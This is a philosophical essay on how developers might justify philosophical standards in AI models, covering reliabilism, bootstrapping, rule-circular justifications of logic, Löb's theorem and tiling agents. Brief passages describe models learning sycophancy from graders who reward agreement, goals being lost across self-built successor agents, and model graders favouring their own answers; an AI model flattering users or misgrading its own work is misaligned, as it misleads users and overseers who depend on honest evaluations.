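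Reid's coal-pit test can't settle the developer's choice between the two rubrics, because it works only when people agree on what counts as a pit, and here each side thinks the other's rubric has led to one. Suppose that 30 percent of late risers have heart attacks and only 5 percent of early risers do, entirely because of the gene. Early risers do better on average, so the average-return rubric rewards an essay that tells people to set an alarm, although the alarm won't protect anybody's heart. Defenders of the average-return rule reply that people who notice an urge to sleep in already have the bad news, so getting up tells them nothing more. The dominance rubric avoids rewarding the alarm essay, but one-boxers will point to how little its followers usually win.

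Sometimes they do agree. A scientific-sounding rubric might give no credit to any claim about minds unless public observation can confirm it. Nobody can directly observe another person's experience, so on a strict reading, an essay that assumes other adults are conscious would get no credit. Only two philosophers in the survey would accept that result.

A consistent methodist would accept the result and train a model that won't grant that its users are conscious. Almost any actual developer would change the rubric. The developer could add an exception for adult humans, but then someone will ask about newborn babies, fish and worms, which 84, 65 and 24 percent of respondents, respectively, thought conscious. The rubric doesn't determine where the exceptions stop. The developer could instead replace the rubric with one based on similarity to beings already known to be conscious. In both cases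 the developer uses a verdict to correct the criterion, as a particularist would.

Logic shows that the rubric and the verdict can't both be right, but it doesn't settle which to give up. Hauptli quotes Moore making the same point about dreams. Moore granted that if he didn't know he was awake, he didn't know he was standing up. But he said he did know he was standing up, so he knew he was awake. The argument is equally valid in either direction, so we have to decide which starting point is more credible. In the case of consciousness, the verdict is far more credible than the rubric, but people disagree about which is more credible in Newcomb's problem.

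Methodists can reply, with good reason, that the verdicts a society finds secure can be terrible, which Chisholm's examples of hands and trees make easy to miss. Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature, and a developer who collected secure verdicts from Aristotle's contemporaries might have trained a model on that one. A general rule that everyone's interests count equally would have correctly ruled it out. It is hard, though, to tell such a case from the one about consciousness, where the rule should give way.

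### The machine sceptic

A machine sceptic thinks that nobody can justify the list of verdicts or the rubric, and so trains no standard of philosophy. The position has some appeal because many people would prefer that a company not impose its philosophical opinions on millions of users.

Chisholm objected to suspending judgment about everything on the grounds that people have two intellectual duties, to believe what is true and to avoid believing what is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm* compares suspending judgment to never betting, which avoids losing but also rules out winning. A developer who declines to train a standard into a model is in a worse position, because the model will still make claims that could be false.

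*Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) points out that the outputs of language models broadly reflect the distribution of views in their training data. If a model copied the split in the PhilPapers survey exactly, then among users who got a definite answer to Newcomb's problem, it would tell 56 percent to take both boxes and 44 percent to take one. The model would be answering by weighted lottery, which isn't a neutral policy and which neither side would defend.

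Training for other purposes also affects how a model does philosophy. If graders reward short, confident answers to questions about cooking and tax, the model's answers about free will are likely to become shorter and more confident too. If graders prefer answers that agree with them, the model may learn to find merit in whatever argument the user has just made. Nobody chose these preferences as standards for philosophy, but they will affect which arguments the model accepts.

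The sceptic might go further and train the model to refuse philosophical questions. The developer then needs a rule for which questions are philosophical. "Is it wrong to eat animals?" presumably is, but the answer to "Should I order the fish?" may depend on it. Refusal is even less useful when a model has to act. In Newcomb's problem, it can take one box, take both, or leave with nothing, and leaving with nothing is the only option that both one-boxers and two-boxers consider foolish. Sextus's sceptics could follow local custom when they had to act, and the closest equivalent for a model is its training text.

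A sceptic can fairly say that leaving a standard in place is different from endorsing it. The user gets the same answer either way, but the difference affects what the company can honestly claim about its product. The inherited habits might be good, since people have written a lot of sensible philosophy, but a developer who has given up on judging philosophy cannot tell whether they are.

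## Reliable without proof of reliability: externalism from 1979

A model that has picked up good habits of reasoning from its training text may be better placed than the developer who cannot tell whether those habits are good. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) argued that people can have justified beliefs without being able to show that they are justified, because justification depends on what caused the belief. His view, process reliabilism, is that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Perception, memory, introspection and good reasoning mostly do, whereas wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation produce a lot of false ones. The process need not be perfect, so some justified beliefs are false.

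Reliabilism is the best-known form of externalism, the view that what justifies a belief can be something the believer cannot detect by reflection. Goldman contrasts his reliabilism with Chisholm's theory, on which people can work out, at the time they hold a belief, whether it is justified. If someone learned a fact from excellent evidence years ago and has since forgotten the evidence, Goldman thinks the belief is still justified, even though the person could not defend it.

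He argues for considering a belief's causes with the example of Nelson, who believes a very complex mathematical truth. Some older theories would count Nelson as justified because the truth could not have been false, so nobody could believe it falsely. But he arrived at it by utterly confused reasoning. A model that outputs a true theorem with a nonsensical derivation is in much the same position.

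Goldman adds two requirements for reasoning that matter for philosophy: it must be conditionally reliable, meaning that it mostly yields true conclusions from true premises, and its premises must be justified. He asks only for conditional reliability because even the best reasoning will produce falsehoods if it starts from false premises. These requirements are rather lenient for long arguments. If each of ten steps has a 90 percent chance of being sound, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are sound is only 35 percent. Goldman concedes in a note that his rules could count the conclusion as justified anyway, and replies that he is describing the ordinary notion of justification, which people formed without thinking about such cases.

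The other qualification concerns contrary evidence. In Goldman's example, Jones has accurate memories of being seven, but his parents, whom he has good reason to trust, tell him that those memories are false. He continues to believe the memories. Goldman judges that Jones isn't justified, because he is ignoring evidence that he ought to use. Goldman therefore requires, roughly, that the believer had no other available reliable process that would have led them to drop the belief.

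### Knowing before having a criterion

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* restates the ancient wheel in terms of sources of belief:

(1) We can know that a belief from a source is true only if we first know that the source is reliable.

(2) We can know that a source is reliable only if we first know that some beliefs from it are true.

A reliabilist rejects (1). A child who sees a dog knows that there is a dog, without having any opinion about the reliability of eyesight. Somebody can later work out a criterion from the verdicts that such knowledge supplies. In the diagram of claims and their supports, the path ends at a claim that no other claim supports, but that is justified by its causal history. Goldman didn't mind people calling this a kind of foundationalism.

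Chisholm could not explain how a particularist's starting verdict can be more than an assumption. Reliabilism can, but only conditionally, since the verdict is justified *if* the process behind it is reliable.

Goldman's procedure was also particularist. He collected cases in which people would call a belief justified or unjustified and looked for a rule that fit them. If a benevolent demon made most wishes come true, wishful thinking would be reliable, but Goldman admitted that his intuitions were unclear about whether it would justify beliefs. He eventually suggested that people call beliefs justified when they *think* the process behind them is reliable. If so, a developer who calls a model's philosophical beliefs justified is relying on their own beliefs about which processes are reliable.

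The American philosopher Ernest Sosa distinguished two levels of knowledge to try to account for both the child and people who want to know more about their sources. Animal knowledge requires only a true belief formed by a reliable process. Reflective knowledge also requires a coherent set of beliefs that includes a view of one's own sources and their reliability. On this account, a model might have animal knowledge about free will, assuming that it has beliefs. For reflective knowledge, it would also need a correct and coherent picture of how it reached its answer and why that method works.

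### Using a source to vouch for itself

The simplest way to get from animal knowledge to such a picture is an argument from a track record, which Alston (1986) considers in *Epistemic Circularity*. Someone lists a large number of perceptual beliefs, checks each of them, and finds that 97 percent were true. But checking the belief that there was a goldfinch outside the window requires looking out of the window, or at least at a photograph, so every premise of the argument depends on perception.

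Alston calls an argument epistemically circular when it relies on a source of belief to show that the same source is reliable. This differs from logical circularity, in which the conclusion appears among the premises. The list of checked beliefs does not include "Perception is reliable", but anyone who uses the list is treating perception as reliable in practice.

Alston argues that the argument can still succeed. Suppose perceptual beliefs are justified just by arising from experience in the usual way, when there is no strong reason to doubt them. Then someone can have justified premises without first having a justified view about perception. The premises support the conclusion by ordinary induction, so the person can end up with a justified belief that perception is reliable.

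The argument won't persuade anyone who really doubts perception, because they will reject its premises. It also can't provide what Alston calls full reflective justification, which requires showing that every premise used at any stage is justified. Anyone who pursues that goal soon has to use the reliability of perception as a premise, which makes the circularity logical. Alston thinks that no belief can be justified in this way. He thinks this is no reason for scepticism, because being justified in a belief doesn't require having justified everything it rests on.

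Arguments for the reliability of philosophical judgment are probably epistemically circular in Alston's sense. Showing that philosophers mostly reach true conclusions requires examples of true conclusions, and without an answer key, we have to do more philosophy to get them.

In a later book, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Alston acknowledged that his result offers little to someone choosing between sources. If crystal-ball gazing is reliable, gazers can show that it is by checking their record with more gazing. He says that giving people this conditional assurance is "to offer a stone instead of bread", since they wanted to know which sources to trust.

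### One hundred out of one hundred

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel turned this kind of reasoning into an objection to reliabilism. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets out his example. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has never checked it and has no evidence about it either way. One day she reads the gauge and reasons as follows:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
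3. So on this occasion the gauge is right.

Roxanne believes step 1 because she can see the gauge, and step 2 because she trusts it. Both processes are reliable, so a reliabilist has to count both beliefs as justified, and step 3 follows from them. After repeating this for many days, she concludes by induction that the gauge is reliable, without ever having looked in the tank. Vogel called the procedure bootstrapping and thought no correct theory of knowledge could allow it.

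Suppose a model answers 100 philosophical questions, then marks its answers by working out each one again in the same way. It finds that all 100 are correct, concludes that it is an excellent philosopher, and reports this. If the model is reliable, simple reliabilism seems to imply that it now knows that it is an excellent philosopher.

But the model would have scored 100 however reliable it was. Suppose the developer initially thinks it equally likely that the model is right 95 percent of the time and that it is right 55 percent of the time. Either kind of model would mark all its own answers correct, so after 100 self-marked answers the odds are still even. If the developer had an answer key, ten correct answers in a row would change the odds to about 236 to 1 in favor of the better model, because the probability of such a run is 0.95¹⁰ for the better model and 0.55¹⁰ for the worse one.

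Stewart Cohen called this the problem of easy knowledge, and argued in 2002 that it affects any theory, not just reliabilism, on which a source can provide knowledge before the thinker knows that the source is reliable. He also described a quicker version, discussed in McBride's *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2017). Cohen is buying a red table for his son, who worries that the table in the shop may be white with red lights shining on it. Cohen reasons that the table looks red, so it is red, so it isn't a white table under red lights. This reasoning can't settle the boy's worry. A model could similarly reason that an argument seems sound, so it is sound, so the model has not fallen for an attractive fallacy.

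### Accepting the circle or restricting it

Peter Markie replies in *Easy knowledge* (2005) that bootstrapping, like other circular arguments, fails only as a way of persuading someone who doubts the source. He still holds that a source can provide knowledge before anyone has shown it to be reliable. But nobody in Vogel's story doubts the gauge. Roxanne merely lacks information about it, and it is hard to believe that she gets any just by reading the dial.

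James Van Cleve defended accepting the circle because he thought the alternative was worse. A theory can rule out easy knowledge completely only by requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they learn anything from it. That requirement is premise (1), which brings back the problem of the criterion. Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge doesn't avoid the choice, because the track-record argument that gives Roxanne animal knowledge about her gauge would also complete the coherent picture she needs for reflective knowledge. Kallestrup nevertheless concludes in *Bootstrap and rollback* that recent attempts to embrace bootstrapped knowledge fail.

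A more promising reply is to keep reliabilism and restrict the reasoning. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that fairly modest restrictions are enough to block the objection. Titelbaum proposes a general principle for deciding what to exclude. He calls an inquiry "no-lose" if it meets three conditions:

- The inquirer isn't already justified in believing the claim.
- The inquirer knows in advance that the inquiry won't justify the opposite claim.
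- The inquirer knows in advance that if the claim is true, the inquiry will justify it.

In Titelbaum's comic example, a king wants to know whether his jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if he has any and convincing inventions if he doesn't. The king will hear the same sort of stories either way, so he can't learn anything from them, even if they are all true. Titelbaum thinks a correct theory of justification must not allow such inquiries, apart from some odd cases such as those involving memory loss.

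A developer can use the principle to reject some tests before running them. If a model that marks its own work is certain to pass, then passing is no evidence. But a test that a model could fail may still be a poor one. Roxanne could check her gauge with a dipstick, and this might well show that the gauge is wrong. But if the same factory made both and put the same mistaken markings on them, they will give the same wrong reading. A second model trained on the same text as the first could likewise share its mistakes and fail to catch them. Titelbaum notes that writers on bootstrapping have said little about what makes a check independent.

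Real models often give different answers to the same question, which makes self-checking slightly more useful than the perfect score suggests. On a yes-or-no question, two independent runs that are each right with probability *r* will agree with probability *r*² + (1 − *r*)². If *r* is 0.9, they agree 82 percent of the time, and if *r* is 0.6, only 52 percent. Low agreement would therefore expose a model that makes mistakes at random. But the runs also agree 82 percent of the time if *r* is 0.1, and a model that makes the same mistake on every run always agrees with itself. A similar issue arises for eyesight. Goldman suggested in 1999 that the relevant alternative to reliable vision is vision that errs at random. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that random errors would produce so many contradictions that people would stop believing their vision was reliable. But it objects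 that the relevant alternative may instead be systematic error, which would leave that belief intact.

### Which process produced the answer?

Goldman pointed out in 1979 that every belief results from many types of process, some broader than others, and that these can have different success rates. The question of which type counts is now known as the generality problem.

Suppose a developer tells a model to list objections before it answers, then gives it Newcomb's problem, and it recommends taking both boxes. With some invented success rates, the possible types might look like this:

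| Type of process | True answers |
|---|---|
| Any network with this architecture, trained or untrained | 5% |
| This model, on questions of all kinds | 90% |
| This model, on philosophical questions | 55% |
| This model, on philosophical questions, after listing objections | 70% |
| This single run | 0% or 100% |

Whether the model's recommendation looks justified depends on which row we use, since the process looks quite reliable in the second row and little better than a coin toss in the third. The architecture is clearly too broad a type, because the same design with random weights would produce gibberish. The single run is too narrow. As Goldman pointed out, if a type has only one instance, every true belief comes from a perfectly reliable process.

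Running the same prompt a thousand times would let the developer measure how often the model is right only if the developer could tell which answers are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes local reliability, which concerns situations closely related to the one at hand, from global reliability, which concerns a type of process across all or many of its uses. Repeated runs concern local reliability. If the model recommends two boxes all thousand times, its local success rate is again either 0 or 100 percent, and nobody can tell which without solving Newcomb's problem.

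Goldman tentatively suggested that a process should count only if it can take beliefs with any content as input. He wanted to exclude processes such as believing whatever the Pope asserts, which would be perfectly reliable if the Pope were infallible. In the table, this condition seems to exclude the rows restricted to philosophy and leave the 90 percent row. The model's knowledge of geography would then help to justify its views on free will, which no sensible developer would accept.

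It is also unclear where the process begins. Goldman limited it, with some hesitation, to events inside the believer's nervous system. The instruction to list objections comes from outside the model, but it changes what happens inside. If the instruction is merely an input, the fourth row doesn't describe a separate process, even though it may be the row a developer cares about most.

People manage without a solution when they talk about eyesight. They know roughly that a good look from 30 yards is better than a glimpse from far away, because they have often walked over and checked. Nobody has success rates for a model's philosophical answers, and the natural categories are less obvious. This also affects a developer who selects models by their scores on checkable questions, since those scores are evidence about the philosophical answers only if the same process produces both kinds of answer.

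### The machine and the person choosing it

If one finished model always recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and another always recommends taking two, externalism allows that one of them knows the right answer, even if it has no criterion of good philosophy and cannot defend itself against Sextus. This improves on the view that a machine needs a justified theory of philosophy before it can know any philosophical truth.

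The developer has to decide which of two models to release. "If its reasoning is reliable, it knows" is equally true of both, so it doesn't help the developer choose. Alston's crystal ball example raises the same problem. The developer needs some evidence that would be more likely if one model were reliable than if the other were. This evidence doesn't have to provide full reflective justification, which nobody can have about anything.

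An externalist can reply that externalism applies to the developer too. If the developer's philosophical judgment is reliable and favours the two-boxer, the developer may know that the two-boxer is the better model without having to prove it. This reply is correct but limited. It would be unfair to demand proof from developers that we don't demand from people who recognise dogs.

But developers have evidence against their own judgment that people looking at dogs usually lack. PhilPapers respondents split over Newcomb's problem, so at most 56 percent of those who chose a definite answer can be right. Among specialists in decision theory the limit is 78 percent, and if one-boxing is right, only 22 percent were correct. A developer who wants to claim that their process is reliable must therefore say why the relevant type of process is narrower than "a trained philosopher thinks hard about the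 problem", and people on both sides can suggest a narrower type that makes their own judgment look reliable.

This puts the developer in a position somewhat like Jones's. If the evidence of disagreement is strong enough that a reasonable person would suspend judgment, Goldman's condition about contrary evidence implies that the developer's belief isn't justified, even if the process behind it is excellent. So the ancient mode of dispute still applies to a theory that seemed to avoid it. It may also apply to a model that has read about the disagreement, since the model has the same evidence. Externalists can answer that disagreement doesn't always require people to give up their beliefs, but then they must explain when it does.

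Externalism is more useful to the developer as a guide to what to investigate. If justification depends on what causes a belief, a developer should study what causes a model's answers, and some causes make answers unreliable whatever the correct answers are. Suppose a model answers yes to users who seem to favour yes and no to users who seem to favour no. If each kind of user asks it every question once, it will be right exactly half the time, and the developer can establish this without knowing any of the correct answers.

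Disagreement between models is evidence of the same kind. If two models give opposite answers to 30 out of 100 yes-or-no questions, they have made at least 30 mistakes between them, so at least one has made 15 or more. We can't tell which one from the disagreement alone, and both models may also be wrong on any number of the other 70 questions.

A developer can use such tests to screen out models that flatter or contradict themselves, but a model that consistently one-boxes and a model that consistently two-boxes could both pass. If the developer then picks the two-boxer, and the judgment behind that choice is reliable, the developer may know that the choice is right. But a colleague who picks the one-boxer can also claim to know that theirs is the right choice, and their employer still has to decide which of them to believe.

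## Justifying a rule of inference by using it

A developer and a colleague who each claim to know which model reasons better might look for common ground in logic. Both presumably accept modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer "B" from "A" and "if A, then B". But even this rule is hard to justify, because almost any argument for modus ponens will use it.

Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford besides writing the Alice books, showed part of the difficulty in *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895). Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a conclusion, (Z), on the strength of two premises adapted from Euclid:

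(1) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

(2) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

(Z) The two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts (1) and (2) but doesn't yet grant that (Z) follows. Achilles therefore asks him to accept another premise:

(3) If (1) and (2) are true, then (Z) is true.

The Tortoise agrees, and points out that he might accept all three premises and still not accept (Z). Achilles adds a fourth premise, that if (1), (2) and (3) are true then (Z) is true, but the Tortoise can accept that too without accepting (Z). When the narrator returns some months later, the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

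Lewis Carroll's Tortoise will add any rule to the premises, but he never applies one. An argument therefore needs at least one rule that somebody applies without listing it as a premise. Developers can run into the same problem when they write principles for a model. Adding the line "apply the principles above" helps only if the model already tends to apply what it reads.

Saul Kripke later argued that nobody can adopt a rule as basic as modus ponens just by accepting a statement of it, because applying the statement to a case already requires using the rule. Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, discuss this argument alongside W. V. Quine's view that experience could lead people to revise logic, much as it leads them to revise a scientific theory. They find Quine's view shocking and think his influence has merely got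 philosophers used to it.

### Two kinds of circle

The argument "modus ponens is valid, therefore modus ponens is valid" is premise-circular, which Alston calls logically circular. It cannot justify modus ponens, because an argument of the same form could be given for any claim, including a false one.

A rule-circular argument uses a rule to show that the rule is valid, without stating its validity as a premise. Boghossian (2001), in *Knowledge of Logic*, gives the obvious example for modus ponens. It relies on the truth table for "if", on which "if A, then B" is false when "A" is true and "B" is false, and true otherwise.

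(1) Suppose that "A" is true and that "if A, then B" is true.

(2) By the truth table, if "A" and "if A, then B" are both true, then "B" is true.

(3) So "B" is true.

"A" and "B" can be any sentences, so the argument seems to show that modus ponens never leads from truths to a falsehood. But the step from (1) and (2) to (3) itself uses modus ponens, though neither premise mentions it.

Several philosophers think that an argument like this can justify its conclusion. Van Cleve defended rule-circular arguments for induction in 1984 on externalist grounds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains. If people can use a reliable rule without first knowing that it is reliable, they can use it to learn about the rule itself. Anyone who allows track-record arguments for perception will probably allow rule-circular arguments too.

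The British philosopher Michael Dummett thought that whether an argument for a rule of inference can use that rule depends on what the argument is for. An argument for modus ponens that uses modus ponens is useless for persuading someone who doubts the rule. But most people who ask why modus ponens is valid don't doubt it and only want an explanation, and they have no reason to refuse one that uses the rule.

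Boghossian adds that a ban on rule-circular arguments would also apply to Quine's followers, not only to people who claim to know logic independently of experience. On Quine's picture, we compare combinations of a theory and a logic and keep the one that fits experience best. To do that, someone has to reason that the best combination is the one that predicts certain observations, that a given combination predicts them, and that it is therefore the best, which takes ordinary logic. If the ban holds, then, nobody is justified in believing the basic laws of logic on any grounds. But the sceptic used those laws to reach this conclusion, so the sceptic isn't justified in believing it either.

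A rule-circular argument can also fail to reach its conclusion, unlike a premise-circular one, which already has the conclusion among its premises. For example, the rule "believe only what observation can confirm" cannot support itself, since no observation confirms it.

### Bad rules that pass

The trouble is that some terrible rules do support themselves. Susan Haack gave a notorious example in 1976, which Varzi, in *Deviant Logic, Fuzzy Logic*, a review of her book of that title, sets out in full. Her rule runs modus ponens backwards: from "B" and "if A, then B", infer "A". Someone who uses it will conclude from a wet street that it has rained, even if a street sweeper has just gone by. Haack called it modus morons, and defended it like this:

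(1) Suppose that "B" and "if A, then B" are true.

(2) Then, if "B" is true, "if A, then B" is true.

(3) By the truth table, if "A" is true, then if "B" is true, "if A, then B" is true.

(4) So "A" is true.

Lines (2) and (3) are both correct. Line (3) has the form "if A is true, then (2)", so the step to (4) is an instance of modus morons. An objection that this step is invalid would be correct, but the argument was about whether such steps are valid, and the defence of modus ponens also used modus ponens in its last step without first justifying it.

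In *The Grounds of Logic*, written more than forty years later, Haack says she never thought modus morons was a good rule. She objected that this kind of defence doesn't distinguish between the two rules. She also rejected Dummett's distinction between persuading and explaining. According to Varzi, she argued that people who already believe in deduction still need persuading that it is justified, since otherwise any belief that everybody held would be justified.

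Induction also has a perverse counterpart, counter-induction. Inductive reasoners expect the future to resemble the past, whereas counter-inductivists expect the reverse, and so expect good luck after a run of bad luck. If we point out to counter-inductivists that their rule has nearly always failed, then by that same rule they have an excellent reason to think it will now succeed.

The philosopher David Papineau accepts that his inductive argument for induction has this counterpart, and that it won't convert a counter-inductivist. He replies that the argument is "not supposed to do very much". On his side's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, the argument is a consistency check on what people already believe. This reply seems fair, but accepting it means giving up on using such an argument to choose between rules.

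The silliest example is "tonk", a connective that the logician Arthur Prior invented in 1960. Two rules govern it:

- From "A", infer "A tonk B".
- From "A tonk B", infer "B".

From "snow is white", we can infer "snow is white tonk the Moon is made of cheese", and from that, "the Moon is made of cheese". Romero Rodríguez notes that tonk lets people prove anything, provided they are allowed to chain inferences.

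Boghossian borrows an argument from Crispin Wright that tonk-users could give for the first of these rules. The tonk-users start from a principle about meaning, that "P tonk Q" is true exactly when ("P" is true) tonk ("Q" is true). The same principle holds for "and". Suppose that P. Then "P" is true, so by the first tonk rule, ("P" is true) tonk ("Q" is true). By the principle, "P tonk Q" is true, and so P tonk Q. The tonk-users have gone from P to P tonk Q, as the rule allows, and could claim to have justified the rule.

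### Rules that give words their meaning

Boghossian wants to accept the argument for modus ponens and reject the rest. He thinks some rules fix what a word means. The word "if", for example, means what it does because people use it in certain inferences, presumably including modus ponens. He proposes that people are entitled to use a rule that fixes meaning in this way without first justifying it, and that a rule-circular argument can justify a belief in a rule only if the rule is of this kind.

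To support the proposal, he argues that someone who wonders whether modus ponens is valid must already have the thought "if A, then B". If having this thought depends partly on the habit of reasoning by modus ponens, then someone without the habit couldn't ask the question. So it makes no sense to demand that people justify the habit before they use it.

Tonk fails the test because its rules don't give it a meaning. When "A" is true and "B" is false, the first rule requires "A tonk B" to be true, since otherwise the rule would lead from a truth to a falsehood. The second rule requires "A tonk B" to be false for the same reason, so no truth table can satisfy both rules. Boghossian also excludes a rule that lets people infer "All snow is white" from any premise, because that rule is not part of what "all" means.

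The restriction has a drawback, which Boghossian accepts. A determined sceptic will deny that modus ponens fixes the meaning of "if", and any argument to the contrary will probably use modus ponens. He concludes that people can have good reasons for a conclusion even when those reasons cannot persuade someone who doubts it.

It is less clear that the restriction picks out the right rules. In 1985 the logician Vann McGee published apparent counterexamples to modus ponens. In one, set just before the 1980 American election, the Republican Ronald Reagan led the polls, the Democrat Jimmy Carter was second, and John Anderson, another Republican, was far behind. It was true that if a Republican won, then if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. It was also reasonable to believe that a Republican would win. Modus ponens gives "If Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will", which looks false, because Carter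 would have won. Most logicians still think modus ponens is valid, but McGee plainly understood the word "if" while doubting the rule in such cases. Timothy Williamson has pressed this point against Boghossian. It is a serious objection because it suggests that people can understand a word without accepting the rules that supposedly define it.

Schechter and Enoch (2006), in *Meaning and Justification*, agree that justification has to stop somewhere and that basic rules are a plausible place, but they think we still need to explain why modus ponens is a good place to stop and modus morons is not. Boghossian offers an explanation but admits that he has no worked-out account of which rules fix meanings. Demont raises a separate objection, that being entitled to use a rule is worthless unless one can also justify the claim that it is valid.

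Even if Boghossian is right about logic, his defence doesn't extend to the rules that divide philosophers. A two-boxer could claim that dominance is part of what "rational choice" means, and a one-boxer could claim the same for picking the option with the best average return. If both were right, they would mean different things by "rational" and wouldn't be disagreeing. They seem to disagree, so at least one of the rules isn't part of the meaning, but there is no truth table to show which.

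### Reasoners that approve of themselves

Huber (2017), in *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction*, remarks that people can be good at induction without knowing how it works or whether anyone can justify it. He thinks they need to know these things when they want to delegate inductive inference to computers. To avoid circularity, he justifies induction by a deductive argument and deduction by an inductive one, with a different goal in each case. But he doesn't claim to have justified the two together relative to both goals, and a developer building a reasoner generally wants to meet both goals at once.

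Suppose, then, that a developer tests a reasoner by asking it to assess its own rules. Take a lamp that shows green on about nine days out of ten and red on the others, and three simple programs that try to predict it. The Follower predicts whichever colour has been more common, and the Contrarian predicts the other one. Each also judges its own record by the rule it uses for lamps, so the Follower expects a good record to continue and the Contrarian expects a bad record to improve. The Hybrid predicts like the Contrarian but judges its record like the Follower. After 100 days, the results might look like this:

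| Program | Correct predictions | Its forecast for its own predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Follower | 90 | Mostly right |
| Contrarian | 10 | Mostly right |
| Hybrid | 10 | Mostly wrong |

The self-check is useful because it lets the developer discover that the Hybrid fails by its own standard, without knowing which rule is correct. But the Follower and the Contrarian both pass. The developer could also repair the Hybrid so that it passes, either by making it predict like the Follower or by making it judge itself like the Contrarian.

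A pass still gives the developer some evidence that a system is good. Suppose 40 percent of candidate systems are coherent and good, 20 percent are coherent and bad, and 40 percent are incoherent and always fail. Among those that pass, two-thirds are good, up from 40 percent of all candidates. The check doesn't change the two-to-one ratio of good to bad among the coherent systems.

Anyone can see which of the two coherent programs to discard, because the middle column of the table is a count of lamps. For questions about free will or rational choice, the developer has only the kind of information in the right-hand column.

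### Löb's theorem

Mathematicians can say exactly how much a formal proof system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. Suppose a system has a definite list of axioms and enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs by coding them as numbers. We might hope that, for every sentence P, the system could prove "If P is provable in this system, then P". Proving all of these sentences would amount to endorsing the system's proofs in advance.

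The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that this hope fails. If the system proves "If P is provable, then P", it also proves P. So if the system cannot prove P, it cannot establish in advance that a proof of P could be trusted.

His argument uses a sentence L that is equivalent, within the system, to "If L is provable, then P". Kurt Gödel had shown how to construct sentences that refer to themselves. The argument assumes that the system proves "If P is provable, then P".

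1. Suppose that L is provable. Then "If L is provable, then P" is provable too, because it is equivalent to L.
2. The system can check proofs, so if L is provable, "L is provable" is also provable.
3. Putting these together by modus ponens, P is provable.
4. So if L is provable, P is provable. By the assumption, if P is provable, then P. Therefore, if L is provable, then P.
5. But that is just what L says. The system can carry out steps 1 to 4 itself, so it proves L.
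6. Since it has proved L, it can prove that L is provable, and by step 4 it proves P.

Now let P be "0 = 1". A system that could prove its own soundness would prove that if it proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove that 0 = 1. Hence a consistent system of this kind can't prove that it will never prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Only an inconsistent system of this kind can prove its own soundness, and it can do so because it can prove everything.

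A developer can add a new axiom stating that everything the old system proves is true. The new system is stronger and can prove that the old system's theorems are true, but not that all of its own are. Adding the same kind of axiom for the new system produces a third system with the same limitation, and so on, much as each grader in a chain needs another to approve it.

### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem became a problem for AI theory in 2013, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff published *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They considered agents that could build other agents, including improved versions of themselves. An agent "tiles" if it would approve a successor much like itself, with the same goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

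In the simplest version, an agent acts only when it has proved that the action serves its goal. Building a successor is an action, so it needs a proof too. The agent can't check each of the successor's actions in advance, because a more capable successor is usually built to find actions its maker couldn't. The agent therefore has to reason more generally that the successor will act only on what it has proved, that whatever it proves is true, and that its actions will therefore serve the goal.

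Löb's theorem blocks the middle step if the successor uses the same proof system as its maker. The agent could still approve a successor with a weaker system, but this fits poorly with self-improvement, because each generation would have a weaker system than the last. Suppose there are ten systems of increasing strength and each can verify only the weaker ones. An agent that starts with the strongest can have at most nine generations of successors.

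Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. They also left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself.

Demski advises settling for probable reliability to address this difficulty, and he bases this advice on the claim that Löb's theorem has no probabilistic counterpart. An agent can expect its successor's conclusions to be right nearly always without proving that they are always right. Löb's argument also relies on exact self-knowledge in its second step, where the system proves that it has proved L. An agent that is only approximately right about its own probabilities needn't satisfy any equivalent of that step.

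This is probably the right attitude for people too, since nobody can prove that they will never make a mistake. But it makes small risks important, because they add up over generations. If each generation has a 99 percent chance of preserving the original goals, and lost goals are never recovered, the goals have about a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 generations. At 99.99 percent per generation, the chance is about 99 percent.

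Nor does probabilistic self-trust help anyone choose between reasoners. The Contrarian also expects to be right most of the time.

### Model graders and their own answers

A language model can grade an essay without first proving that its judgments are sound, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it from doing so. If anything, models rate their own work too highly. *Play Favorites* (2025), by Evangelia Spiliopoulou and colleagues, compared scores from nine models acting as graders with ratings by human experts, using more than 5,000 pairs of prompts and answers. The human ratings provided a separate estimate of each answer's quality, so a model wouldn't count as biased just because it wrote better answers. Some models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (both from 2024), still gave systematically higher scores to their own answers. They also favoured answers from other models in the same family,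 so a developer can't remove the bias just by using a closely related model as the grader.

A model's preference for its own answers isn't always a fault. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues had models compare their own answers with other models' answers in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. These subjects have an answer key, so the researchers could tell when a model was right to prefer its own answer. The stronger models' preference for their own answers was mostly justified, but when they got an answer wrong, they were more likely than weaker models to prefer it. Having models write out a long chain of reasoning before judging made them less likely to prefer their own wrong answers.

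Both studies needed a standard from outside the model, either expert ratings or an answer key. In philosophy, only expert ratings are available. If a model prefers its own essays defending two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, it will look biased when the raters are one-boxers and discerning when they are two-boxers.

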